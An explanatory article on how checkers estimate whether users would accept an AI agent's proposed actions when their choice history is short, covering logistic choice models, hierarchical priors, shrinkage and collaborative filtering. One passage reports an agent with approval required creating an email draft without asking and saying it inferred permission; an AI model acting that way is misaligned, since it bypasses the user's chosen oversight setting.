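# Checking an AI agent's actions for people with little choice history: population priors and cold start

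## Checking an agent's action against a short record of choices

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that operates other software to carry out tasks for a person, such as booking travel, buying goods, sending messages, and sharing files. Each step it is about to take for the person is a *proposed action*. A *checker* judges the proposed action before it runs, and either approves it, asks the person about it, or blocks it. The checker can base this decision on the person's own past choices if they have faced many similar ones. Otherwise it has to rely on other people's choices, which causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

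Suppose Ines asks her agent to get her to Milan on a Friday. The agent finds a 9 a.m. flight, priced at $160 non-refundable or $210 refundable, and proposes to buy the $160 ticket. Before the purchase goes through, the checker looks up Ines's earlier travel decisions and finds two. In March she chose a refundable 9 a.m. ticket at $240 over a non-refundable 6 a.m. ticket at $180. In September she chose a non-refundable 9 a.m. ticket at $150 over a refundable 6 a.m. ticket at $190. The checker uses these choices to estimate how likely Ines is to accept the new ticket. It leans toward approving the purchase if the estimate is high and toward blocking it if the estimate is very low. In between, it asks her.

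Ines's two bookings are her *choice history* for this action, meaning the record of her past decisions that bear on it. A useful entry records what she turned down as well as what she bought, because a purchase is evidence of taste only in comparison with the alternatives. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tests predictions of this kind on datasets that include London travel diaries, which pair every trip with the routes, times and costs of the ways of travelling that the person did not take.

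*Cold start* means that a person's choice history is empty or too short to predict from alone. (Arcanjo and colleagues use the term only for a person with no observed choices.) The checker then depends on a *population prior*, which is what it assumes about a person from other people's choices before it uses the person's own. A prior can make predictions much more accurate. When bank customers chose between two credit-card offers, a model with no information about anyone's tastes predicted 51% of the choices correctly, about the same as chance. A model that had learned from other customers' choices predicted 74% correctly for people new to it.

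### A simple model of acceptance

The usual way to turn tastes into a probability comes from economics. Each option has a value to the person, computed as a weighted sum of its attributes, and the weights describe the person: so many dollars for the right to a refund, so many for not getting up at four. Let $V$ be the value of the proposed action minus the value of the alternative. Then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V/s}}$$

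This is the logistic curve. At $V = 0$ the person is as likely to accept as to refuse, and the probability of accepting rises towards 1 as the action becomes better for them and falls towards 0 as it becomes worse. The scale $s$ represents the influence of everything the model leaves out, such as a bad mood or a meeting that might move. When $s$ is small, a few dollars of advantage nearly determine the choice, and when it is large, people's choices look erratic. Arcanjo and colleagues use the version for several options, in which the probability of choosing one is the exponential of its value divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' values. With two options, this reduces to the formula above.

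Their version assumes that a person's weights stay the same from one choice to the next. This assumption is convenient but often false. For example, someone who flies to a wedding in June and to a job interview in July may well pay for a refundable ticket on only one of those trips.

The model became known for forecasting the choices of large groups. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed it for travel choices in 1971, recalls in Access Magazine how his team used it to predict ridership on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before the trains ran. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Such errors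 can offset one another in a forecast for a whole region, but not when a checker judges one purchase for one person.

### Why two choices settle so little

Let $T$ be the dollar value to Ines of departing at 9 a.m. rather than 6 a.m., and let $R$ be the dollar value to her of the right to a refund. In March she paid $60 more than the alternative for a ticket with both, which suggests that $T + R$ is above 60. In September she saved $40 and got the later departure but gave up the refund, which suggests that $R$ is below $T + 40$. The nonrefundable ticket now on offer has the same departure time as the refundable one and costs $50 less. It therefore suits her if $R$ is below 50, but her two earlier choices do not determine whether it is.

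Two quite different people fit the record. Call one the late riser, who dislikes early flights and cares nothing for refunds, and the other the hedger, who dislikes early flights almost as much but puts a high price on being able to cancel. With illustrative numbers, and $s$ set at $20, the model gives:

| If Ines is a | 9 a.m. start is worth | Refund is worth | Chance of making both recorded choices | Chance of accepting the $160 ticket |
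|---|---|---|---|---|
| late riser | $70 | $0 | 62% | 92% |
| hedger | $60 | $90 | 62% | 12% |

The late riser and the hedger would have produced Ines's record with the same probability, so the record doesn't help the checker tell which type she is. Its prediction therefore depends on how common each type is among other travellers. If these are the only two types, the estimate for Ines is 76% when four in five travellers are late risers and 28% when only one in five is.

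It is slightly unlucky that neither booking isolated the price of a refund, but short records generally have gaps like this. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats a person's weights as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. A choice between two options reveals only which side of a boundary the point lies on, and each further choice cuts away another part of the space. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) calls what remains the *ambiguity set*, meaning all the preferences consistent with the answers so far. This assumes that people never answer in error. If a person can choose against their own tastes, as the logistic model allows, a choice makes part of the space unlikely but doesn't remove any of it.

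*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to estimate a person's weights to within an error $\epsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of attributes. The proof is a counting argument. A comparison has at most three outcomes (better, worse, equally good), so $Q$ comparisons can produce at most $3^Q$ different records, and no method can tell apart more kinds of people than there are records. Two comparisons allow at most nine records, too few to capture much of the variation in people's tastes across six attributes of an airline ticket (price, hour, refund terms, number of stops, baggage allowance and carrier). The bound applies even to methods that pick each comparison for what it will reveal, whereas Ines made her choices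 because she needed to travel.

### Cold start after years of use

Even someone who has used an agent for years has no relevant choice history when it proposes a kind of action that is new to them. For example, a checker can infer something about how Ines treats money from two hundred grocery orders, but not whether she would let the agent send her payslips to a landlord.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on requests that often leave out details the user's history can't supply. The agents use a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented user, with 3,051 recorded events, and receive 130 requests across 26 apps, each with some personal detail missing. In 58.5% of the requests, at least one missing detail is nowhere in the history. For example, if the user asks for a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, past reservations identify the restaurant, but not what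 time the user wants to eat tomorrow or how many people are coming. The researchers wrote the requests this way on purpose, so the 58.5% is not an estimate of how often the gap occurs in ordinary life.

Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, completed 91.6% of the required operations but got a whole task right, including the personal details, only 47.7% of the time. It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user could supply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for about 11%. For the rest, the agents mostly guessed or used a default.

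A long history can also contain little useful evidence if the person's habits have changed. Ten of the requests in *iPrefBench* depend on such a change, as when a traveller who booked window seats for years has recently chosen aisle seats. Only the recent bookings are then good evidence, and there may be few of them.

### Liking the outcome and permitting the action

Even if the checker knew that Ines was a late riser and put her acceptance at 92%, that would not be enough to let the agent buy the ticket. The 92% is the estimated chance that she would say yes if the agent asked, but if the checker approves the purchase, the agent doesn't ask. A person can want something and still want to decide for themselves whether to buy it.

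In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. Yan judged whether each action was permitted by two standards: whether the assigned task required it, and whether the participant wanted the agent to do that sort of thing automatically, only after asking, or never. These standards can conflict. The task requires the agent to pay for the airport ride that the user requested, but the user may still want the agent to ask before paying. The agent also offers to add $12 of travel insurance, which is outside the task because nobody requested it, though some travellers would be glad to have it.

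People's willingness to grant a permission also depends on things that don't affect the action's outcome. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found people significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake. If an agent gets a calendar entry wrong on Monday, Ines may be less willing to let it buy a ticket alone on Tuesday, even though the mistake has no effect on the ticket. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that authorization should be explicit, revocable and tied to a task, so that permission to do one thing in an account does not become permission to do anything there.

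An entry marked "approved" in a choice history might reflect a preference, trust in the agent, or neither. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people also approve requests out of fatigue. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a person may be rejecting one step or the whole approach behind it.

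Refund terms therefore matter twice in Ines's case. They are an attribute of the ticket, with the value $R$ in the model, and they also determine how much a wrong approval costs her. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that make a decision suitable to delegate: the person can state their preferences in advance, a machine can verify the result, and the stakes are low or the step is reversible. By that test, it counts a nonstop round trip under $500 as highly delegable. But Ines can cancel a refundable ticket that the agent wrongly buys, whereas she would lose $160 on a nonrefundable one. The acceptance probability alone does not reflect this difference.

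### How agents get permission at present

Current systems get permission in three main ways: the person approves each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions automatically, or the person sets standing rules in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research papers and systems with per-user permissions. They also tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

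The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. Four of the five asked the person about individual actions at least some of the time, and ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, which users could not give in advance. Asking keeps the person in charge but takes up their attention, and people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much. When the agents did not ask, control mostly passed to a language model that users could barely inspect or steer. With Claude's setting on "Needs approval", the agent still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked about this, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings.

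Twelve of the 21 research systems try to reduce the person's effort. Six of these let people write their rules in plain language, and five predict the right permissions from context, such as the request itself. Only one, the system by Wu and colleagues, predicts them from a limited set of the person's own earlier permission decisions, which is the kind of check Ines's ticket requires. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. This is a serious gap for a checker that turns old decisions into new approvals, because one approval given while tired could keep authorizing purchases for years.

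The closest thing to a working example is the coding agent described in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026). Its checker fits a logistic model, of the same family as the one above, to a developer's approvals and denials. The model uses thirteen features of each proposed action, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and how often the developer has approved or denied before, and its weights are updated after every decision. If the score is high, the action runs silently. If it is middling, the action runs and a line in the summary records it for later inspection. If it is low, the agent stops and asks. Only fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder, can prohibit an action outright, and the checker applies them first. Before the developer has made any decisions, the model relies on synthetic examples that encode its designers' engineering assumptions.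 These assumptions serve in place of a prior drawn from a population of developers.

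## Hierarchical models: combining a population prior with a few choices

A checker with access to other people's records can estimate the population prior with a *hierarchical model*, so its designers don't have to guess what a newcomer is like. At the lower level of the model, each person's choices depend on their own preferences. At the upper level, those preferences vary between people according to a population distribution, which the model learns from everyone's choices together.

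The checker first fits the population distribution to existing records. It then treats the newcomer as a random draw from that distribution, so its first estimate for them is the same as for any other newcomer. Once they have made some choices, it applies Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the preferences that make those choices more likely. The result is the *posterior*. To predict whether the person would accept a proposed action, the checker computes the probability of acceptance under each possible set of preferences and averages these probabilities using the posterior weights.

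The estimates for Ines came from a small version of this procedure, in which the population contained only late risers and hedgers. Statisticians call the procedure *partial pooling* because it falls between fitting each person separately and fitting one set of preferences to everyone.

### Two populations with the same average

Some actions need only one number per person. Suppose that after booking a hotel, an agent proposes to send the hotel the traveller's mobile number, and that each traveller accepts such proposals with a fixed probability $\theta$ of their own. A convenient distribution for $\theta$ is the Beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), which has mean $a/(a+b)$. After a traveller has accepted $k$ of $n$ proposals, the posterior is Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), and the predicted probability that they accept the next one is

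$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as $a$ extra acceptances and $b$ extra refusals that the person never made.

Now take two populations that both accept 80% of the time on average. In the like-minded population, $\theta$ follows Beta(16, 4), and about 96% of travellers have a $\theta$ between 0.6 and 0.95. In the divided population, $\theta$ follows Beta(0.8, 0.2). About half of those travellers accept more than 95% of the time, and about one in six accepts less than half the time.

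| The person's record | Next acceptance, like-minded population | Next acceptance, divided population |
|---|---|---|
| no choices | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| one refusal | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| two refusals | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| one acceptance, one refusal | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| two acceptances | 0.82 | 0.93 |

In the like-minded population, two refusals mostly reflect chance (perhaps both hotels looked dubious). In the divided population, they are good evidence that the traveller belongs to the minority who don't give out their number. Two refusals lower the prediction to 0.27 in the divided population, but the same drop takes 40 refusals in a row in the like-minded one. A checker that stored only the average acceptance rate could not distinguish these cases, so the spread of the prior matters as much as its mean.

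The formula is also a weighted average of the population mean and the person's own acceptance rate, with weight $(a+b)/(a+b+n)$ on the population mean. This pulls the estimate towards the population mean, an effect called *shrinkage*. After two choices, the weight on the population mean is 91% in the like-minded population and 33% in the divided one.

### How strongly to shrink

The same structure holds for quantities measured in dollars, such as $R$, the value to Ines of the right to a refund. Suppose that $R$ varies across travellers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, that the checker can get noisy readings of Ines's own value (by asking her, say), and that a single reading is off by a typical amount $\sigma$. If both distributions are normal and $n$ readings average $\bar y$, the best estimate is

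$$\hat R = (1-B)\,\bar y + B\,\mu, \qquad B = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}$$

The shrinkage weight $B$ falls as readings accumulate. It is large when readings are noisy or when people hardly differ.

Suppose the average traveller values a refund at $40, with $\tau$ = $30 and $\sigma$ = $60, and two readings for Ines average $90. Then $B$ is 2/3 and the estimate is about $57. Eight readings with the same average would reduce $B$ to 1/3 and raise the estimate to about $73. The nonrefundable ticket saves her $50, so moving the estimate from $40 to $57 makes the refundable ticket seem the better choice. But after two readings the standard deviation of the estimate has fallen only from $30 to $24, so there is still a 39% chance that she values the refund at less than $50.

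### Several tastes at once

When a choice involves several attributes, a person's weights form a preference vector, $\beta_i$. The usual hierarchical model draws it from a multivariate normal distribution, $N(\mu, \Sigma)$, where $\mu$ holds the average weights and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. The logistic formula then turns the vector into choice probabilities. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the corresponding shrinkage formula:

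$$\bar\beta_i = (I - B_i)\,\hat\beta_i + B_i\,\mu, \qquad B_i = \left(I + \Sigma X_i'X_i/\sigma^2\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\hat\beta_i$ is the estimate from the person's own choices alone, and $X_i$ lists the attributes of the options they faced. The formula is exact for continuous outcomes with normal noise and approximate for logistic choices.

Because $B_i$ is a matrix, a choice about one attribute can change the estimate for another. Suppose that $T$, the value of leaving at 9 a.m. rather than 6 a.m., and $R$ both have a standard deviation of $30 across travellers, with a correlation of 0.6. If choices that bear only on departure times raise the estimate of someone's $T$ by $20, the estimate of their $R$ rises by $12, even though they have never faced a choice about refunds. With no correlation, the estimate of $R$ would not change. This is useful at cold start, but the correlation describes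 the population and may be wrong for the person. For example, a parent who can't leave before the school run may pay a lot for the later flight and nothing for a refund.

Some short records of a person's choices don't yield an estimate on their own. Rossi and Allenby (2003) point out in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that many shoppers never buy some of the products on offer during the period when their purchases are recorded. The best-fitting weights for these shoppers are infinite, because assuming a stronger dislike of an unbought product always fits the record better. The prior then supplies most of the estimate.

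Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, model the value of an item to a person as a consensus value shared by everyone plus a personal deviation, both of which depend on the item's features. Predictions for someone with few or no recorded choices therefore rely mainly on the consensus value.

The checker should average its predictions over the whole posterior. Using the average preference vector is quicker but, as Rossi and Allenby warn, it ignores uncertainty and leads to overconfidence. With four late risers to every hedger, averaging the two predictions gave Ines a 76% chance of accepting the $160 ticket. A checker that assigned her the average refund value of $18 would compute 83%, even though no traveller in this population has that preference.

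### Learning the population from short records

The population distribution has to be inferred from people's choices. A full hierarchical analysis estimates it together with each person's preferences, usually by simulation. The program starts with a guess about the population and uses it, along with each person's choices, to draw plausible preferences for that person. It then draws plausible values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ given everyone's preferences, and repeats the two steps thousands of times. The results include the uncertainty about the population.

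*Empirical Bayes* is a shortcut that estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, define the right prior as the one under which the model reproduces the observed distribution of choices across the population. Such a prior satisfies

$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,p(z \mid x)\,\right]$$

where $z$ stands for a person's preferences and $x$ for their record. In words, the prior must equal the average of everybody's posteriors. This suggests a procedure: start with a broad prior, compute each person's posterior, average the posteriors to get a new prior, and repeat.

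Shen and colleagues tried this on a survey in which each respondent made 16 choices among digital cameras, with the option of buying none. They fitted models to the first few choices and predicted the last four. Models fitted to each person separately did badly with few choices. The learned prior did best once the models had 9 to 12 choices per person. With fewer, a broad, handwritten prior centred on indifference to every attribute except price did best.

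This result casts doubt on whether a learned prior can make a checker work well at cold start. But the experiment shortened every respondent's record at once, so when the model saw three choices from one person, it had also learned the population prior from people with three choices each. A checker whose other users have long records has more to learn from. A newly launched checker, whose users are all new, is in much the same position as the models in the experiment, and a cautious hand-written prior may work better for it at first.

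### A guarantee about the total

The best-known argument for shrinkage doesn't assume that a population distribution exists. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) calls it "an astonishing decision-theoretic result". Charles Stein showed in 1956 that if someone estimates three or more quantities from one independent, equally noisy normal measurement of each, there is a method with a lower expected total squared error than taking the measurements at face value. This holds whatever the true quantities are. In 1961 Stein and Willard James gave an improved estimator, which shrinks every measurement towards zero. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later described a version that shrinks towards the group's average $\bar x$. With $k$ measurements $x_i$, each with noise of variance 1, it is

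$$\hat\theta_i = \bar x + \left(1 - \frac{k-3}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}\right)(x_i - \bar x)$$

The estimator pulls the measurements most of the way to their average when they scatter little more than noise alone would produce, and barely moves them when they scatter widely, because the sum in the denominator is then large. *The Stein Effect for Frechet Means* (2020) recounts that Efron and Morris interpreted the original estimator as empirical Bayes, meaning that it estimates the spread $\tau^2$ from the data and uses that estimate to set the amount of shrinkage.

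The theorem concerns the sum of the errors. *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, a textbook quoted in *The James-Stein Estimator*, puts the catch plainly: the method improves overall performance "at a possible danger to individual estimates". The normal formula shows who is in danger. When the checker knows $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error for a person with true value $\theta_i$ only if

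$$(\theta_i - \mu)^2 < 2\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$$

With the refund numbers and two readings, shrinkage helps travellers whose value is within $60 of the average, which is about 95% of them. It cuts the typical error from $42 to $14 for someone who values a refund at the average of $40, but raises it from $42 to $62 for someone who would pay $130. Across all travellers the typical error falls from $42 to $24, so a developer who looks only at the overall error will not notice that the estimate got worse for the traveller at $130.

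The classical theorem also requires every measurement to be equally noisy. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) uses adapted versions of the original estimator because the paper's estimates are neither equally noisy nor independent. A checker's estimates are also unequally noisy, since one user may have two relevant choices and another two hundred. Hierarchical models handle this automatically, because each person's shrinkage weight depends on their own $n$.

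### What a short purchase history adds

Much of the evidence on real choices comes from marketing, where records are short, as they are in a checker. Rossi and Allenby note that in most product categories, stores' checkout records rarely hold more than 20 purchases per household. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996) estimated how much money such a record is worth. They fitted a hierarchical choice model in which each household's demographics help set its prior and its purchases then update it, and used the model to decide which coupons to send to whom. Targeting with even a rather short history produced a net revenue gain 2.5 times that of sending everyone the same coupon. With a single observed purchase, the gain was still 50% larger than the blanket coupon's.

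They used the same demand model to choose the coupons and to calculate what the coupons would earn, so an error in the model could have inflated the result. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, separated the two steps. They fitted ten kinds of model to 15 months of supermarket records for mayonnaise and used each one to choose who should get a discount. They then estimated the profit from those choices using data from later shopping trips on which the actual price happened to match them.

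Offering no coupon earned $5.50 per hundred customers, and giving everyone one earned $6.45. A logistic model in which customers differed only by basic demographics earned $5.74, and a neural network with the same information earned $5.87. Adding summaries of past purchases raised the neural network to $7.41. The hierarchical model, which learns from purchases directly, earned $7.53 with basic demographics and $7.48 with more of them. The standard errors are between about $0.30 and $0.50, so the results don't show whether the hierarchical model or the neural network with purchase summaries is better, but the value of purchase history is clear. However, these households appeared in the data every month, so the study is weaker evidence that two or three choices are enough than it is that purchase history is more useful than demographics.

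Smith and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much its coupons earned. A random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) using only basic demographics gave the highest average probability to what customers actually did, 0.941, but its coupons earned $5.24, less than offering no coupons. Most of the models scored close to 0.93, probably because people buy no mayonnaise on most trips and any model can predict that. A checker's overall accuracy could mislead its developers in the same way if nearly everybody would accept most of the proposed actions.

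### Hierarchical models against pretrained ones

Liu and Zhang argue that every method for estimating individual tastes from sparse records is a form of shrinkage, and that the methods differ in where the shared prior comes from. A latent-class model pulls each person's estimate towards one of a few segments, while penalized regression pulls it towards an average with a strength that the analyst tunes. The newest such method is the *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given example rows from a real table, it predicts new rows without refitting. Its prior consists of the regularities it learned in training. Nobody can read a $\mu$ and a $\Sigma$ off such a network, or see in which direction it has pulled a particular person's estimate.

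They compared one such network, TabPFN, with hierarchical Bayesian models on the yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers choosing among four brands. They held back each shopper's last three purchases and predicted them from the earlier ones. The table gives the share of held-back purchases in which the shopper bought the brand that the model rated most likely.

| Purchases recorded | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN as released | TabPFN with extra training on these shoppers |
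|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 62.4% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| 11–20 | 68.7% | 79.8% | 72.7% |
| 21–40 | 88.9% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| over 40 | 94.9% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| all shoppers | 74.5% | 77.2% | 76.9% |

A model that assumed every shopper had the same tastes scored 47.6%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from letting tastes differ between shoppers. The choice between the two methods matters much less. TabPFN was faster, taking 4.4 seconds compared with 70.4 for the other method.

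The top row is the closest to cold start, because holding back three purchases per shopper left only two to seven to learn from. The released network did worse than hierarchical Bayes on these shoppers, although Liu and Zhang write that a pretrained prior should in principle be good at cold start, since it can work from a single observed choice. The network overtook hierarchical Bayes only after extra training on the population's own choices, and that test used an older version of the network. Its lead was small. Of the 93 purchases held back from the group's 31 shoppers, the retrained network predicted 60 correctly and the hierarchical model 58.

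The released network's overall lead, 227 correct predictions against 219, is also somewhat doubtful. Its setup was the best of 37 that the researchers scored on the same held-back purchases. Five shoppers account for about 91% of the gap in the paper's main measure, which scores the probability given to the chosen brand. Liu and Zhang suggest that the network does better for shoppers with medium-length records because the hierarchical model's normal prior distorts its estimates for atypical shoppers. That is plausible, but they also ran two hierarchical models with more flexible priors, and neither beat the one with the normal prior.

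### When the prior misleads

A known weakness of the normal prior is that its thin tails make extreme people very improbable, so the model pulls their estimates strongly towards the centre. Rossi and Allenby warn that if people fall into two groups, a normal prior can shrink the estimates so much that the groups disappear. In the population with four late risers to every hedger, the normal distribution with the right mean and spread peaks at a refund value of $18, which is nobody's value, and places every hedger two standard deviations from the mean. Adding more people won't fix this, because the prior's shape still matters while each person's record is short.

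One remedy is a prior that mixes several normal distributions, so it can represent groups of people with different preferences. But in the mayonnaise study such a prior led to slightly lower earnings than a single normal distribution, and in the yogurt study its predictions were slightly worse. Short records may not contain enough information to estimate the extra detail. Both studies also scored the models on totals over all customers, so better estimates for a few unusual people would barely affect the scores.

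Even a prior with the right shape can also mislead if it was learned from people unlike the newcomer. The model assumes that the newcomer comes from the population it was fitted to, and two choices can't confirm this. Early users of an AI agent are probably more relaxed about delegation than those who arrive later, so a prior learned from them would initially overestimate how likely later users are to accept an action. If the early users were also similar to one another, the prior would be narrow, and a cautious newcomer would have to refuse many times before the checker's estimate fell far enough. The coupon and yogurt studies don't test this, because their models predicted later choices by the same customers they had learned from.

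Trying to fix the mismatch by shrinking towards the average of a group that resembles the newcomer can increase the error. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) explains that someone who chooses the target from the same data they are about to shrink, without reliable independent knowledge of where the true value lies, loses the protection of the James–Stein result and will probably make a larger error than with no shrinkage. For example, if a checker places Ines among the late risers because of two bookings and then pulls her estimate towards the typical late riser, it counts those two bookings twice.

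Finally, there may be too few people to estimate the spread. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) notes that the classical estimator needs at least four measurements before shrinking them towards their average guarantees a lower total error. A useful estimate of the spread takes many more people than that, and it also needs repeated choices from the same people. If every traveller has answered the question about their mobile number once, the like-minded and the divided populations look identical, with 80% acceptances in each. A second answer distinguishes them, because among travellers who refuse the first time, 24% of the like-minded population and 60% of the divided one refuse again.

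With ten travellers and two answers each, that difference is very hard to detect. The expected number who give the same answer twice is 7.0 in the like-minded population and 8.4 in the divided one. A count of eight has a probability of 23% in the first case and 29% in the second, so it is only weak evidence for the divided population. A checker with those ten records could justify a prediction of 0.73 or of 0.27 for someone who has refused twice. Empirical Bayes would pick one estimate of the spread and treat it as known, while a full hierarchical analysis would average over the possible spreads and give a figure in between. With 200 travellers, the expected counts are 139 and 168, far enough apart for the data to distinguish the two populations.

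## Collaborative filtering: borrowing from people with similar records

A hierarchical model needs a description of every option, such as a ticket's price, time and refund terms. Many proposed actions are hard to describe this way. For example, there is no agreed list of attributes for sending someone's payslips to a landlord, and a designer who makes one up may leave out what people care about. *Collaborative filtering* needs no such description. It predicts a person's choices from those of people whose recorded choices are similar. It uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of request. Each cell holds that person's decision, or is empty if none is recorded.

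Suppose Ines's agent wants to send her payslips to a landlord, and the checker has these records:

| | Phone number to hotel | Passport scan to airline | Payslips to landlord | Card details to shop | Heart rate to insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | refuse | allow | refuse | | |
| Ben | allow | allow | allow | allow | |
| Carla | refuse | | refuse | allow | |
| Dev | allow | refuse | allow | | |
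| Elif | | | | allow | |
| Ines | refuse | allow | ? | | |
| Noah | | | | | |

More than half of the cells are empty, and real tables are usually emptier. Four people have decided about payslips, two each way, so the column's average doesn't help.

### Neighbour methods

The oldest approach compares Ines's row with everyone else's. For each person who has decided about payslips, the checker looks at the requests that both they and Ines have decided, and computes a similarity: agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of shared requests. Ana agrees with Ines twice out of twice and scores 1. Carla also scores 1, on a single shared request. Ben agrees once and disagrees once, for a score of 0, and Dev disagrees both times, for −1. Counting "allow" as 1 and "refuse" as −1, the checker then takes a vote on the payslips, weighted by similarity:

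$$\frac{(1)(-1) + (1)(-1) + (0)(1) + (-1)(1)}{1 + 1 + 0 + 1} = -1$$

The result is the strongest possible prediction that Ines will refuse. Dev's approval counts as evidence for refusal, because Dev and Ines have disagreed so far.

Two choices are far too few to justify that much certainty. A stranger whose choices are unrelated to Ines's, and who allows 70% of all requests, would match her one refusal and one approval with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. In a table of 200 such strangers, about 42 would look like perfect neighbours by chance. One remedy is to shrink each similarity towards zero when it is based on few shared requests, so that the prediction relies more on the column's average.

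Noah has no recorded choices and so shares no requests with anybody. The similarity formula therefore gives zero divided by zero, and the checker can only offer the column average, the simplest kind of population prior. Nobody has decided about heart-rate data, so the checker has no votes to count in that column, even for Ben, who has the longest record.

### Matrix factorization

Neighbour methods also fail for Ines and Elif, who both have records but share no column. *Matrix factorization* gets around this by summarizing each row and each column in a few numbers. It gives every person $u$ a vector $p_u$ and every request $i$ a vector $q_i$, and predicts the decision $r_{ui}$ as the product $p_u \cdot q_i$. The program chooses the vectors that minimize

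$$\sum_{\text{filled cells}} (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda \Big(\sum_u |p_u|^2 + \sum_i |q_i|^2\Big)$$

The program takes the filled cells and computes a score for every cell, including the empty ones. The person's vector serves the same purpose as the preference weights $\beta_i$ in a hierarchical model, but the program infers the requests' attributes from the table, so those attributes may be impossible to interpret.

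The simplest version uses one number per person and one per request. In the table, everyone who refuses to share a phone number also refuses to share payslips, while the passport decisions follow no clear pattern. Suppose the fit therefore gives the first two requests a value of 1 and the passport request a value of 0, with $\lambda = 1$. Ines's number is then

$$p = \frac{\sum_i r_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i^2 + \lambda} = \frac{(-1)(1) + (1)(0)}{1 + 0 + 1} = -0.5$$

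and her score for the payslips is −0.5. The penalty $\lambda$ has pulled the estimate halfway back to zero, which is shrinkage again. For Noah both sums are empty, so the formula gives 0 and every score is 0. The same thing happens to the heart-rate request, whose own number stays at 0 for want of decisions. Practical versions add an average for each column, and Noah then gets that average.

### Graph methods

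A newer family of methods treats the table as a network, in which people and requests are points and each recorded decision is a link between them. He, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, describe a simple and widely used version. Every person and request starts with a vector, as in matrix factorization. The program then replaces each person's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the requests they are linked to, does the same for each request with the people linked to it, and repeats this a few times:

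$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\, e_i^{(k)}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of requests linked to person $u$, and $N_i$ is the set of people linked to request $i$. The denominators keep the vectors from growing and give less weight to requests that many people have answered. The final vector is the average of the vectors from all rounds, including the starting vector, and the predicted score is again the product of the person's vector and the request's vector.

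After two rounds, Ines's vector contains something of everyone who answered a request that she answered. After four it contains something of Elif, whom the passport and card requests connect to her through Ben. Too many rounds make all the vectors alike, which is one of the reasons that He and colleagues give for averaging over rounds. (Some personalized reward models for language-model assistants use graphs of people in a similar way.)

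He and colleagues arrived at this design by removing parts from a more elaborate network. On one of their datasets, removing two standard neural network components raised recall, the share of held-back items that the model recovers, from 0.155 to 0.174. They attribute this to each point in the graph having only an identity number, which gives the extra components no content to work on. The same fact explains the trouble with newcomers. Noah has no links, so the sum above is empty in every round, leaving only a starting vector that no recorded decision has adjusted.

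A checker can't use the method unchanged, because a table of permissions has to record refusals as well as approvals. He and colleagues designed it for clicks and purchases, where a link means that the person chose the item and no link means only that they didn't. Such a graph would leave out refusals. Ines would keep her link to the passport request but lose her refusal to share a phone number, the more informative of her two decisions, and would then look as much like Ben as like Ana.

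### A test on permissions for AI agents

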